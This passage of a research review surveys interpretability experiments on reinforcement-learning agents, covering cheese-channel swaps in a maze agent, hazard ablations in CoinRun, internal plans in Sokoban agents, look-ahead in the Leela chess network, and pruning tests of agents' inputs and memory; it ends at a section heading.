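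| 11 random other channels | average change in probabilities | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55, a cheese channel | average change in probabilities | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52, chosen at random | average change in probabilities | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The results at the fork are good evidence that the channels pass on the cheese's position. The 11% means that they also pass on something else, or that the swap itself disturbs the later layers. The swap might disturb them because the mouse was usually in different positions in the two mazes. The experimenters recorded activations from each second maze once and reused them for every position of the mouse in the first.

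The averages over all squares are weaker. A matched swap of the cheese channels has 70% of the effect of a mismatched one, and more effect than any swap of the random channels. According to the earlier post, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, found these numbers a little weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were right. The team suspected that they had picked channels with unusually large effects on the actions, which would raise the effects of both matched and mismatched swaps. The comparison with random channels supports this explanation, because only the cheese channels show a clear difference between the two kinds of swap.

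The choice of measure also makes the averages look worse. From most squares in a maze, the shortest routes to two different places begin with the same step, so even a perfect swap would change little on those squares. A reader of the post objected that many tiny changes in unimportant squares can hide a few important changes, and suggested comparing where the agent would spend its time before and after the swap.

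After a mismatched swap, the mouse often took the route the hypothesis predicts. When the copied activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to where that cheese had been. When the cheese had been far from the top right, the mouse mostly ignored its location and headed for the top right, much as it often ignores real cheese in such positions.

### Steering the mouse by hand

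Mini and colleagues also edited the channels directly. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to some square of the maze, and the mouse often went towards that square. To measure how well this worked, they removed the real cheese and calculated

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the actions on the shortest path to the target square and $s_0, \dots, s_{t-1}$ are the situations along the way. This is the typical probability of taking the right step, given that the mouse has made no mistakes so far.

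In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average per-step probability of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Because the probabilities multiply along a path, this difference doubles the chance of walking straight to a target ten steps away, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network gets information about the cheese through routes other than the 11 channels. This is likely, since they picked the channels by eye from a single layer, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Real cheese produces a natural pattern in each channel, while the edit changes one number per channel by an amount the researchers tuned by hand. Real cheese could also have worked better because the edit imitates that pattern poorly. Copying all 11 channels from a run with cheese on the target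 square would be a fairer comparison. If real cheese still worked better, the 11 channels could not be the only route.

### When the training mazes hide the difference

In a later experiment on the same agent, a researcher found channels in the last convolutional layer that seemed to encode directions. The activations in channel 121 had a large sum when the path to the cheese led up, and usually a small one when it didn't. In mazes like those in training, a sum above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up.

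When the cheese was outside its usual corner, a large sum often meant that the path to the top-right *corner* led up. The mouse still went up about 95% of the time. So the channel doesn't reliably pass on the direction of the cheese, and "go up" describes its effect better. The training mazes could hardly have revealed this, because the cheese and the corner were nearly always in the same direction. The hypothesis "the cheese is up" would have passed a test that used matched swaps only between training mazes.

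The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. Zero is a sensible replacement because the channel is often close to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of mazes, compared with 40% before. It succeeded in 15.7% of mazes where it had previously failed, and failed in 3.5% where it had previously succeeded. This shows that the channel influences the mouse's route, and that the influence is mostly harmful in these mazes. It doesn't show why the channel responds to the corner. Several other channels seemed to correspond to directions, so the mouse's tendency to head for the corner probably doesn't depend on this one alone.

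### A goal, or a belief about where the cheese is?

The earlier post described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked why the channel didn't simply represent the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese, the agent's model of its location should change, and the agent would then act differently to reach the same goal.

One of the researchers replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the agent towards a place, normally wherever the cheese is. By this definition, channel 55 is part of the motivation even if it supplies only a location. Another researcher pointed out that different cheese channels seem to encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze, while editing channels 55 and 88 had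 wider effects that were similar to each other.

The reader accepted that motivations must be built from simple parts, but still thought the distinction mattered for control. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing its belief about where an object is won't reliably make it do a chosen kind of task, such as sorting balls into baskets, but changing what it values might. The researcher agreed, and said this kind of control wasn't the main purpose of the work.

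The swaps described so far can't show whether the feature passes on the position of the cheese or the position of whatever the mouse wants. Both would produce the same results, because in this maze the two positions are the same whenever the mouse goes for the cheese.

Other results support the belief reading. The mouse sometimes ignores an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so later layers or other channels must help determine whether it pursues the place that channel 55 marks. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between a layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting this vector from the layer's activations made the mouse much less likely to choose the path to the cheese, often with the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two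 squares of the original position. Adding the vector had no effect. This makes sense if the network already fully registers the cheese, but would be surprising if the vector were a desire for cheese that the experimenter could strengthen.

A decisive test would need an agent whose destination is not always the object's location. Suppose someone trains a mouse to approach cheese when the maze has a green border and to avoid it when the border is red. An experimenter could copy a channel's activations from a green maze into a red one with the cheese in the same place. The mouse should start to approach the cheese if the channel passes on the place to go, but should keep avoiding it if the channel passes on only the cheese's location, since that is the same in both mazes.

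*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes using linear probes to search for goals and comparing them with probes trained on the raw observations. This comparison helps check whether the network has made the information easier to read, but it would still take a swap or an edit to show that the agent acts on it.

### An agent with several targets

In 2026, researchers trained a maze agent that collects up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. They replayed the same walk along a corridor four times, each time with a different key or the gem at the end. They found that the same channels responded to all four objects at different overall levels, rather than a separate set responding to each. The channels' activity rose and fell almost in parallel (the average correlations were 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next).

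The researchers then put the objects in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze with no locks, so the agent could go to any of them first. Normally it went to the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. They explain the first result by noting that average activations rise as the agent collects objects, so adding to them makes the network respond as if the blue key were already gone. They aren't sure why subtracting leads to the red key.

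Large uniform shifts like these can produce activations that never occur in normal play. Another of the researchers' experiments is more convincing because they set activations to zero, which is within the normal range. Strongly negative activations marked the regions where the agent still had to go. When the researchers set these to zero in three arms, the agent went to the fourth every time. It still avoided those three arms when the researchers shuffled the objects, whichever object was in each arm.

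This suggests that the activations mark places to visit rather than particular objects, which is closer to representing a target than what channel 55 does. But they may only represent a belief that *something* is there. The marks also disappear when the agent collects an object, but a simple object detector would respond the same way, because the object disappears too.

The agent with one target and the agent with several also differ in their training and in their number of convolutional layers (15 and 5), and most of the results for the second agent come from a single saved copy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that an agent develops special channels for a single target but shares channels between several.

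### Making an agent blind to one hazard

In 2020, researchers used a different method to find out what a feature is for. Their agent played CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past moving enemies and circular saws to reach a coin at the far right. They calculated how much each activation in one layer contributed to the agent's estimate of future reward, and grouped these contributions into a few directions. One direction seemed to respond to saws and another to enemies moving left.

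To remove a direction $v$, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

so that this layer no longer received anything along $v$. Each direction was close to a single channel, so the edit was nearly the same as setting that channel to zero. They tested every version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

| Agent | Killed by a saw | Killed by an enemy moving left | Killed by an enemy moving right |
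|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Sorting the failures by cause shows what the agent uses the features for, whereas a fall in the overall success rate would only have shown that it uses them. Sorting also rules out general damage as the explanation for the failures. The second edit also raised deaths from enemies moving right, possibly because some enemies change direction.

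The last row, where the saws were truly invisible, has the same role as moving the real cheese. The agent died from invisible saws two and a half times as often as it died from saws after the edit, so it must have other ways of detecting them. Repeating the procedure made the agent at most about half blind to saws before its other abilities suffered.

### Choosing features on unfamiliar levels

In normal CoinRun levels, the coin also seemed to raise the agent's estimate of future reward. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) moved the coin elsewhere in the level. Both their agent and the agent from 2020 ran past the coin to the end of the level, unless they happened to bump into it. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the search for features on levels with moved coins, no single feature picked out coins any more, and the coin generally no longer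 raised the estimate.

Jacob Hilton, who had led the 2020 work, agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level. But he criticised this analysis of its features because jbkjr and Langosco had used the modified levels both to choose the features and to measure their contributions. The original coin feature might still contribute something on those levels, but too little for the search to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the features on normal levels and then measuring them on the modified ones. He also pointed out that the modified levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so they were less familiar to the 2020 agent than the researchers may have realised.

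Another problem with choosing features by their contribution to the reward estimate is that the agent doesn't use that estimate to pick its actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their agent that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

Hilton noted two possible reasons why the coin feature might contribute less on the modified levels. The early layers may respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers may give the same response less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture of the two. To tell them apart, an experimenter could record the feature's activation at the coin on a normal level and copy it to the coin's new position on a modified one. If the reward estimate then rises as it does on normal levels, the early layers were responding less to the moved coin. If it doesn't, the later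 layers no longer respond to the feature in the same way. Recording the action probabilities in the same runs would show whether the coin feature affects where the agent goes.

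## Do agents that seem to plan use their internal plans?

Researchers can sometimes predict an agent's moves from its activations dozens of steps before the agent makes them, but this might not mean that the agent has a plan. In a game without chance, the current position and the agent's policy largely determine its later moves, so a powerful probe might compute those moves from activations that encode only the current board. Even if the activations do encode the later moves, the agent may not use that information, as with any probe result.

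Three findings together would make a convincing case that an agent uses a plan:

- Its activations encode its future moves.
- Editing the encoded moves changes the actual moves in the way the edit predicts.
- Removing the encoding harms play most in situations that need foresight.

The first two are not enough without the third. For example, the last units before a network's output encode the next move, and editing them changes that move, but they are not a plan.

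### A puzzle that punishes haste

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push against a wall can make a level impossible to solve.

The most studied agent is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. Its network has three recurrent convolutional layers. Each layer has an internal state of 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for each square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries its state over to the next move. Each run is called a tick.

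The agent solves more levels if researchers make it stand still for a few steps at the start. This is expected of an agent that plans, but it doesn't show what the network does with the extra time.

### Rewriting the route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never".

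Each probe was given only the 32 activations at one square of one layer, yet it did far better than a probe that received the raw board at that square. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-board probe a lot but barely helped the activation probe. So the network had already combined information from around the board and stored it at the square where it applied.

To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The intact agent takes the short route. They then edited the state at chosen squares by adding a vector from the probe:

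$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k,$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the state at square $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is the direction that the probe associates with answer $k$. They added the "never" vector along the short route at every step. They also added one direction vector to start the agent, or the box, along the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

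| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits marked only the beginning of the long route and discouraged the alternative, and the network filled in the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes decoded a new plan along the long route after the edit.

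The results for the agent's own route are less conclusive than they look, because random vectors also sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time. That rate varied greatly from one random probe to another, so some arbitrary disturbances on the short route were evidently enough to make the agent avoid it. The box results in layer 3 are harder to explain this way, since random vectors succeeded only 4.1% of the time. The levels were also simple, and the 200 of each kind came from rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

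Evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is more qualitative. In some levels, the decoded plan first followed an impossible route, then changed to a possible one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. Versions of the agent saved at different points in training benefited more from thinking time if their plans were easier to decode, though both could simply improve as the agent gets better at the game.

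### Accurate probes with little control

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on levels that greedy play can't solve. They call a plan "causally represented" if a simple probe can read it and editing the network's state changes the agent's future actions to match. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance. For comparison, the median solution to a level in the ordinary training set takes 30 steps.

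Their edit was more precise than simply adding a vector. If $h$ is the state and $p$ the probe's direction for the desired move, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

They also set the scores of the other directions to zero, then checked whether the agent's actions matched the edit. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how well edits made with that probe controlled it.

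| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Cases where at least one alternative worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probes for the agent's direction and the next box were fairly accurate but gave almost no control, so probe accuracy alone would not have shown that only the box directions have a strong effect.

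For the last column, Taufeeque and colleagues tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked, because they had noticed that the agent often didn't follow edits that would have trapped a box. But three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The same calculation gives 20%, 16% and 13% for the other rows, very close to the measured values. The higher figures therefore don't show that avoiding traps explains the failures, and the average column better measures how much control an edit gives.

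Edits to the agent's direction worked over 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues but only 7.1% of the time in the 2024 study, though the two tests were very different. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route, step by step, on levels where an alternative route was open. The 2024 study edited only the current square, on levels where the position of the boxes often dictates where the agent must stand. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it. They suspect that the state at other squares still contradicted the state at the edited square.

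### Time to think

The same study offers some evidence that the plan matters most when the agent needs foresight. Giving the agent six steps to think at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, and by more on levels with longer solutions. On the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too early. During the thinking steps, the decoded plan grew longer and more accurate.

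The agent also seems to use extra steps to improve its plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps in these cycles with other steps taken at the same point in an episode. The decoded plan was worse when a cycle began (an F1 score of 51%, against 68%), and it then improved faster, by 0.96 percentage points per step instead of 0.60. Giving the agent six steps of computation before its first move removed about 75% of its early cycles. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the same number of steps instead of walking a cycle, it then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

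This makes it likely that most cycles extend the plan. It doesn't show that the agent *searches*, which the researchers define as comparing several complete plans and picking the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search, because they found no sign that the network stores a value for each plan, and because the benefit of thinking time was unrelated to how much work a standard search program needed on the same level.

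### Reading the plan from single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues showed that a probe is hardly necessary. They inspected all 96 channels of the agent's state and found that many stand for a single direction. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Some channels cover the next ten steps or so and others cover later moves, so the network can store two plans for the same square, such as when one box has to cross it to the right and a second box has to cross it downwards later.

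The researchers classed 59 channels as *path channels*, which hold the movements of boxes, the agent or both. The other 37 hold the immediate next action, the locations of objects, or nothing that the researchers could identify. To test the classification, they erased the channels' memory by setting their previous values to zero at each step and letting the network recompute them from the current observation. The channels could still respond to the board, but they couldn't carry a plan from one step to the next.

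Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence that the agent relies on a stored plan. However, all the levels were of medium difficulty. The case would be complete if the same ablation did little harm on levels that need no foresight.

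The researchers also edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action, again counting a success if any alternative worked.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
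| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The channels in the first two rows have the highest success rates, but they hold only the next action, not a plan, so editing them is close to editing the output. They also belong to the group whose memory could be erased with little damage, presumably because the network recomputes them at every step. These channels would therefore rank first by edit success but near the bottom by the damage from memory loss.

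Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the earlier probes found a representation that predicts the agent's actions but doesn't cause them, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement results support this, since the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. The evidence for boxes is weak because the scores of 82.5% and 86.3% have overlapping error margins and come from different sets of situations. The agent channels may still score low because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included situations where it was.

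### How the network builds the plan

Because the plan sits in identifiable channels, the researchers could see how it grows by examining the convolutional filters, or *kernels*, that connect those channels. Suppose a box can reach its target by going right and then down. The plan forms roughly as follows.

1. Kernels that read the board activate "right" at the box and "down" at the square above the target.
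2. *Plan extension kernels* lengthen both segments. One set extends "right" forwards from the box, a square at a time, and another extends "down" backwards from the target. Other kernels carry activation from the "right" channel into the "down" channel, which allows a turn. They are weaker than the straight ones, so the plan tends to turn only when it can't continue straight ahead.
3. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the extension. If a segment runs into an obstacle, the kernels carry the negative values back along it and erase it, so another route can take its place.
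4. If two routes leave the same square, their short-term channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but both stayed active when the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. They also multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, which let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level even though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Each of these demonstrations used a single level, but the channels, the extension kernels and the mutual inhibition also appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained separately.

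This account explains more than a high success rate for edits could, because it describes how the plan arises, using kernels that are the same on every level. It also shows that the agent may need little "evaluation". Each step reduces the agent's reward, but the activations don't encode the length of a route. The agent tends to prefer short routes because a short route connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the others. By manipulating this process, the researchers could make the agent take the longer of two paths.

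Finding a plan's encoding seems much easier than finding out how an agent uses it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans, without access to the published answer. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' 11 main findings. They did better on the probing results than on the interventions or on how plans develop, and they missed the finding that the agent plans from both ends.

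### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers who study look-ahead usually turn the search off and use only the *policy network*, which takes one board position and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, the network plays better than most amateurs. It learned from games in which search chose the moves, so it may have learned some of what the search found.

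The network is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads move information between squares. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and at the *target square*, where it lands.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether squares that matter only for later moves affect the network's choice of current move. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook then checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, the information it stores at h4 should affect how strongly it favours moving the knight to g6.

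The researchers chose chess puzzles that need foresight. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those in which a small, weak network gave any of the winning player's moves a probability above 10%, or in which Leela gave any of those moves a probability below 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results therefore show that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

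For the patching experiment, the researchers paired each puzzle with a second board that differed in one small detail, such as an extra pawn. They picked a detail that made the winning move bad in Leela's assessment but hardly affected the weak network. They then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the run on the altered board into the run on the original.

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's target and the altered square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The altered square had the greatest effect in early layers and the first move's target had the greatest effect in late layers, as one would expect if information travels from the third move's square to the first's.

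One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry much of this information. In 29.8% of puzzles, the strongest of its 4,096 connections ran from the third target square to the first. Setting only this third-to-first connection to zero lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect, so general disturbance doesn't explain the result.

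Another experiment makes it more likely that h4 matters because the network takes into account a rook arriving there, rather than because the square is a weak point on the present board. Some of Leela's heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between, such as a rook's square and the others in its row and column. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third target square through the heads that match the piece making the third move. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses the matching heads to compute what that piece would do on its new square.

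A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The third move was unusually easy to identify because the puzzles all have one clear solution that Leela finds.

### Longer lines and other puzzles

As a side effect of the filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. This is usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where the single connection in L12H12 even mattered less than all the others together.

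Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square and found that the look-ahead mechanism depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's target square and the third move lands elsewhere. When no other move shares the first move's target square, no single head has a large effect. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while a second head, L12H17, is more important in some longer lines that don't.

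Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the network's choice of move in most types of puzzle, strongly in some and barely in others. A probe could identify the seventh move's square better than chance, though not well, and the seventh move seems to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. L12H12 carried information from the fifth move's square in much the same way as from the third's, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate one for each distance.

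Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play at a time. Cruz took 609 puzzles with two lines that were about equally good and patched the squares of one of them. Patching the first square of a line made the network favour the other line, and patching the third square often did too. So the network takes the later moves of both lines into account.

Probes could decode the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear direct effect when they were distinct from the squares of the player's own moves. Leela may not use this information, or the information could affect its choice through several squares at once, or self-repair could hide the damage from patching. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela truly plans or has learned very sophisticated patterns.

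The depth of a network's important attention heads doesn't seem to be a good measure of foresight. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, which imitates human players at a chosen skill rating, by removing each of its 128 attention heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2,500. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered lay deeper on average, by 0.88 layers for one kind of knight move that attacks the king and queen together. But checkmates in one, two and three moves showed about the same shift. If deeper layers simply computed moves further ahead, the shift should have been larger for the longer mates.

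### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network's failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the *logit lens*, which removes the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and has the output stage pick a move from what remains. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the full network preferred a different one. They call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

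A correct move might appear at one of 15 layers by luck, so they repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the one connection in L12H12 again lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one example, cutting the connection lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was working and affected the output, but the network still played a different move.

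The change often happens very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention heads, so the final feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately, must have displaced it. The correct line usually involves a sacrifice (87.3%), while the network's chosen move was usually a quiet one (68.3%). Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations shortly before the end so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

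This supports the explanation but isn't a clean test of it. On a general set of puzzles, the same shift also led the network to solve 34.4% of those in which the correct move had never ranked first at any layer. Sacrifices are common in puzzles, so any push towards aggressive play will make some correct moves more likely, whether or not the network has already found them. The recovery rate for forgotten puzzles in that set was higher, at 62.4%, which suggests that the shift both uncovers solutions the network had found and favours the kind of move that tends to be right.

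The last layer does harm in these positions, but it makes the network much stronger overall, so its preference for safe play isn't simply a fault. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the policy read just before the last layer was rated 1,670.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a newer Leela network. White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move 28.8% and a more cautious pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defending White's own position. Their detailed analysis covers one position, so it shows that such mistakes happen in another Leela network but not how often.

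### Computed, influential and decisive

The forgotten puzzles show that three easily confused properties of a feature are distinct. A feature is *computed* if the network calculates it, *influential* if changing it changes the action distribution, and *decisive* if changing it changes the action the agent takes.

A feature can influence a network's choice without deciding it. Suppose a network chooses between a sacrifice and a quiet move in two different positions. Look-ahead adds 3 to the log-odds of the sacrifice in both positions, while a preference for safety subtracts 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

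| Position | Probability of the sacrifice | Without look-ahead | Without the preference for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for safety (−1) | 88% | 27% | 95% |
| Strong preference for safety (−4) | 27% | 2% | 95% |

Removing look-ahead lowers the log-odds by 3 in both positions, so by that measure look-ahead is equally influential in each. But removing it changes the preferred move only in the first position.

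Log-odds reductions like those Jenner and colleagues measured therefore establish influence. Leela finds the right move in their puzzles, so a large enough reduction would change its choice, but an average reduction of 1.88 doesn't show how often that happens. A reduction of that size would lower a move's probability from 90% to 58%, and the move would still be the top choice. The share of puzzles in which the top move changes would better measure whether look-ahead is decisive.

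Sandmann and colleagues report such a share for an intermediate stage, using the forgotten puzzles in which patching showed the network looking ahead and the correct move ranked first one layer before the end. When they cut the single connection in L12H12, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. In that 29.9%, look-ahead was decisive for the policy one layer before the end but not for the network's final choice.

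Other results show that a network can compute something without any sign that the result affects what the agent does, as with the opponent's replies in Cruz's experiments. By contrast, the next-action channels in the Sokoban agent almost perfectly determine its action, but they only pass on a choice that the path channels have largely determined.

Whether a feature is decisive also depends on what counts as the agent. The full Leela engine uses the policy network's probabilities to decide which moves to examine first, so the difference between 5.8% and 1.0% can affect how soon it examines the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the network's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. The search chose the correct move in 99.4% of them and devoted 93.1% of its effort to that move on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution that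 the network had found and rejected. The full engine also plays the correct move given enough search, but it would need less search if it took its probabilities from one layer earlier.

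## What does pruning show about an agent's memory and inputs?

Pruning a network means deleting some of its connections or units. In reinforcement learning, the word refers to three operations. Only one of them, deleting parts of an agent after training, directly tests what that agent uses.

| Operation | What the researcher tests afterwards | What an unchanged score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete parts of a finished agent | the same agent without those parts | this agent can earn its score without them |
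| Delete parts, then train again | a new agent | the remaining parts are enough to learn the task |
| Extract a simpler model from the agent, then prune the model | the model | the model can earn its score without the pruned parts |

### Deleting inputs and memory from a finished agent

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, cut every connection leaving one input of a trained policy and did not retrain it. They then listed every situation the altered policy could reach in a model of its environment, and used a program called a model checker to compute the exact probability of a chosen outcome. Unlike an estimate from sampled episodes, this probability has no sampling error and accounts for even rare disasters. A taxi agent was still certain to finish two jobs after they cut one coordinate of the passenger's location. In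 another task, cutting an input called x lowered the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25.

The taxi agent may still use the coordinate, since it could finish both jobs by a different route. The collision result is also hard to interpret, because cutting an input's connections is the same as setting the input to zero. The second agent therefore acted as if x were always 0, and part of the damage may come from that false value rather than from losing the input.

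Deletion can also weaken a signal without removing any information, as when the toy agent loses unit a but keeps b. Strengthening what remains can then make up for the loss. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) found a similar effect in recurrent networks trained on tasks from neuroscience. Its method keeps each connection with a probability that depends on its estimated importance, then strengthens the ones it keeps. Combining random selection with strengthening was essential to preserving the networks' function, and it also greatly improved a simpler rule based only on connection weights.

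Gross and Spieker's method works only for policies without memory. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* tested memory in trained agents that keep a record of up to 32 recent steps and a short summary of everything earlier. Clearing the summary, or preventing the policy from reading it, removed its benefit. Copying in a summary from a different task steered the agent towards that task. The copying experiment is stronger evidence because general disturbance could explain a loss of performance but is unlikely to steer the agent towards one particular task.

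Agents may also use memory in tasks that don't require it. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built games in two versions, one that shows the agent everything relevant and one that hides part of it. They measured how strongly each past observation $o_t$ affected the agent's estimates at the end of a stretch of play:

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(a) \rVert_1}{\sum_i \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(a) \rVert_1}.$$

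Here $Q(a)$ is the return the agent expects after action $a$, and the gradient measures how much $Q(a)$ responds to a tiny change in the observation. In the fully visible games, the effect was spread across the episode for every type of memory tested, even though the latest observation is all an agent needs and so should account for the whole effect. An unfamiliar event could also contaminate the memory and disturb the policy long afterwards.

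### Turning a recurrent agent into a finite-state machine

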